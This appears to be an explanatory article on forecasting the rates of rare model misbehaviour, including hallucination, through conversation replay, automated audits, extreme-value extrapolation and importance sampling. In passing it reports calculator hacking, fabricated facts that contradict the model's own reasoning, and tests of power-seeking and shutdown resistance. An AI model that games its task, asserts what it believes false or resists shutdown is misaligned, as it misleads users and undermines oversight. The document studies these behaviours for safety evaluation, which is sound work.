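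Rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations, although conversations from a longer period would cover more kinds of use.

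### How rare a new behaviour the audit could detect

The forecasts cover behaviours the researchers already knew about. To look for unknown ones, Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations. They calculated that the audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies.

They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten such behaviours. To keep the total risk of missing any of them below 5%, they allowed a risk of 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is then the lowest rate that satisfies

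P(fewer than 10 occurrences in *N* replies) ≤ 0.05/10

With *N* at about 700,000, θ is 0.00286%, which corresponds to about 20 expected occurrences. The rule of three would give a much lower figure, about 0.0004%, but it assumes that the researcher would notice a single occurrence.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. How reassuring this is depends on whether the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that occurs ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. In a retrospective test, it would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but that was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

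The threshold applies to new kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't limit how well ordinary hallucinations can be measured. If 1% of 700,000 replies contained a hallucination, there would be 7,000 such replies to study. Some kinds of hallucination could still be too rare to find. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a made-up drug dose that would be lethal might well be rarer than that.

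### The same grader before and after release

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. Using one grader makes the two rates comparable, but a successful forecast then predicts how often the grader will flag the behaviour, which may differ from how often it occurs. Williams and colleagues say their graders have passed earlier validation but may be imperfect.

If the true rate is 1% and the judge from the running example grades outputs both in testing and after release, the forecast could exactly match the rate measured after release even though both are nearly three times too high.

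A shared grader can also hide a bad forecast, because false flags make the two rates look closer than they are. If the true rate were 0.5% in the simulation and 1% after release, that judge would make the forecast look off by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2. OpenAI's grader flagged the tracked behaviours too rarely to have made many false flags, but most of its flags could still be false. Finding out would require people to check samples from before and after release.

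### The result for fabricated facts

One of the simulation's worst forecasts was for fabricated facts, the behaviour that sounds most like hallucination. It predicted 127.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2, less than half the real rate, which rose by a fifth to 322.3.

Without this one behaviour, the simulation would have had a better average score than the assumption of no change. When Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, they mistakenly entered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Correcting that number moved the average from slightly favouring the simulation to slightly favouring no change. Neither difference was statistically clear.

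However, the category differs from hallucination in the sense used here. A reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true although its **chain of thought**, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates that it isn't. The grader reads that reasoning and doesn't have to check the claim against an outside source. If a model mistakenly writes that Ada Lindqvist was born in 1902 and nothing in its reasoning casts doubt on the date, the reply doesn't count. A reply does count if the model described the date as made up in its reasoning, even if the date happens to be right.

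That helps explain why the rate is only about 0.3% of replies, while OpenAI found major factual errors in 5% to 9% of answers to everyday prompts. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details produced false positives in this category for GPT-5.5. So the study doesn't show how well simulation would forecast hallucinations that fail an external-support test. With a grader that looks up evidence, the method could be used to forecast those, but someone would have to compare its forecasts with real use.

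### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

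Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, rewrote the last reply in each of about 100,000 randomly sampled conversations. The rates of 19 behaviours in the rewritten replies were then used to predict the rates in real use. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The predictions were rough, but the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000, so the old conversations still gave useful information about which failures were common and which were rare.

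For three of the models, Williams and colleagues compared WildChat directly with recent private conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat did much worse on six behaviours, including fabricated facts, that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps). They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the average error they give for all the misalignment categories, a factor of 3.6, since the six make up most of those categories. The two figures probably use different measures, so the size of the difference between the six and the rest is uncertain.

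Outsiders also have trouble measuring fabricated facts because they usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but a category whose definition depends on the model's reasoning is hard to measure without it. Testing whether outside evidence supports the reply would avoid this problem, since the judge needs only the reply and the evidence.

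Anyone measuring hallucination on WildChat would still have to allow for its age and its mix of conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A reply to "hello" contains few claims that could be wrong, so including those conversations would lower the response-level rate.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

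A replay can count only the failures that occur in its sample. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one. Two groups of researchers have tried to estimate how often such rare failures happen by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing one.

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good reply 999 times and a bad one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's chance of producing a particular bad reply, then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts to a much larger number of prompts.

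Let *p* be that chance, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher *p* gives a higher ψ. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the riskiest prompts roughly follow a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test. To forecast the riskiest of *n* prompts, they set *S*(ψ) to 1/*n* and solve for ψ, which gives

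ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Suppose the line gives a failure probability *p* of 0.1% for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 1% for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −ln *p* falls by a third of its current value each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

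The forecast depends heavily on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot. It also assumes that the tested prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users start asking for different things.

They tested the method on dangerous instructions about chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. They made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set contained, for example from 100 prompts to 100,000. For the dangerous instructions, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the real value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off.

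None of these experiments concerned hallucination, which would be harder to study this way. For most of the experiments on dangerous instructions, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give any of 364 wrong dates for a birthday. A researcher would have to draw many replies to each prompt and have a judge check them all. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of sound replies, a prompt with a real failure rate of 0.1% would appear to fail about 2% of the time. The ten prompts with the highest measured failure rates might then be the ones whose sound replies the judge most often flags by mistake.

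### Making failures common and correcting for it

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use **importance sampling** to reduce the number of replies needed for each prompt. They make a version of the model that fails more often, sample from it, and correct for the change.

For a prompt *c*, let *p*(*x* | *c*) be the probability that the original model gives reply *x*, and let *q*(*x* | *c*) be the same probability for the altered model. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if a judge calls the reply a failure and 0 if not. With *k* replies from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

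(1/*k*) · Σ [*p*(*xᵢ* | *c*)/*q*(*xᵢ* | *c*)] · *h*(*xᵢ*)

If the original model fails 0.1% of the time, 500 of its replies have about a 61% chance of containing no failures. Suppose the altered model fails 20% of the time and every failure is 200 times as likely as before. Its 500 replies contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/200. The weighted total is 0.5, and dividing by 500 gives 0.1%, the original model's failure rate. In practice the weights differ between replies, and a few large ones can make the estimate unstable.

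The researchers create the altered model by adding a fixed pattern to the original model's internal activity, which pushes it towards failure. They then mix the altered model with the original to keep the two similar. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't do it with ChatGPT. The altered model must be able to produce every failure that the original can, or the estimate will be too low.

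Estimates from 1,000 replies by the altered model mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies in tests of harmful requests on five small open models. Angell and colleagues say they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

They tested the method on hallucination with two of the small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 20 leading questions that could prompt a model to make something up. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was smaller than for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because hallucinations were more common on the chosen questions. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each reply for hallucination, apparently without looking anything up, so the experiment tested the sampling method more than the accuracy of the labels.

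The questions also weren't typical of ordinary use. Angell and colleagues explain that an ordinary prompt has a negligible chance of producing a hallucination in this sense, so they chose prompts that produced one often enough to check the method against brute-force sampling. They suggest applying the method to a realistic mix of everyday prompts in future work.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may say little about a similar one. When the researchers had another model reword the harmful requests, one request's chance of getting a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19%. They therefore combine estimates from many prompts. If *F*(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure rate is no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

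1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the limit, a batch of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. This kind of prediction worked well when Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict results for the other 70%, but both groups came from the same collection.

The worst prompt's failure rate helps judge whether a disaster is likely, but prevalence is the average failure rate over all the prompts people send. When about 1% of claims are hallucinated, checking one reply to each of many ordinary prompts estimates that average directly. For much rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying extra conversations of the kinds most likely to produce them, then weighting the results to match the real mix of conversations. This method still misses a failure that depends on a new feature if none of the old conversations would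 trigger it.
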